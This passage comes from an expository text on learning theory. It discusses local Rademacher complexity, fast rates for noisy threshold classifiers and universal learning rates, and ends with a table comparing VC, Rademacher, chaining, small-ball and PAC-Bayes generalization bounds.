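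The corresponding refinement for Rademacher complexity is local Rademacher complexity, developed by Peter Bartlett, Olivier Bousquet and Shahar Mendelson in a 2005 paper, which takes the supremum only over predictors close to the best one. For thresholds that disagree with f* on at most a fraction μ of the objects, the largest deviation is of order √(μ/n), while the excess risk is (1 − 2p)μ. The minimiser cannot lie where the excess risk is much larger than the deviation, so its μ is at most of order 1/((1 − 2p)²n). This rate is fast and has no logarithmic factor. The radii in Mendelson's small-ball analysis of least squares come from a similar balance.

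All these rates are worst cases over a set of distributions. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) instead fixes the distribution and lets n grow. For labels without noise, the only possible rates are then exponential, linear and arbitrarily slow. A single distribution can be far from the worst case, as in the two-point threshold problem, where the failure probability was 2^(1−n).

### The methods side by side

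| Method | Assumptions | What it bounds | Dependence on the data | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | Independent examples, two-valued classifiers | Largest gap over the class | None beyond the sample size | Infinite for rich classes, pessimistic for easy distributions |
| Rademacher complexity | Independent examples, bounded loss | Largest gap over the class | Through the distribution of the objects, which the sample can estimate | Same error term for every predictor, slow rate unless localised |
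| Chaining | Sub-Gaussian or similar increments | Expected supremum of a process | Through distances between index points | Entropy integrals can be too large, and good majorising measures are hard to find |
| Small-ball method | Projections that are rarely near zero | Quadratic form from below, over a set of directions | Through the width of a randomly signed sum of the data | Poor constants, very large samples for sparse data |
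| PAC-Bayes, fixed prior | Exponential moment for each index point | Average under every posterior | Through the divergence of the posterior from the prior | Infinite for single predictors in a continuum, large for thresholds on huge domains |
| PAC-Bayes, ghost-sample prior | Independent examples, bounded loss | Average under every posterior, including point masses | Through the unordered pairs of training and ghost examples | Needs a divergence bound that holds for unseen ghost samples |
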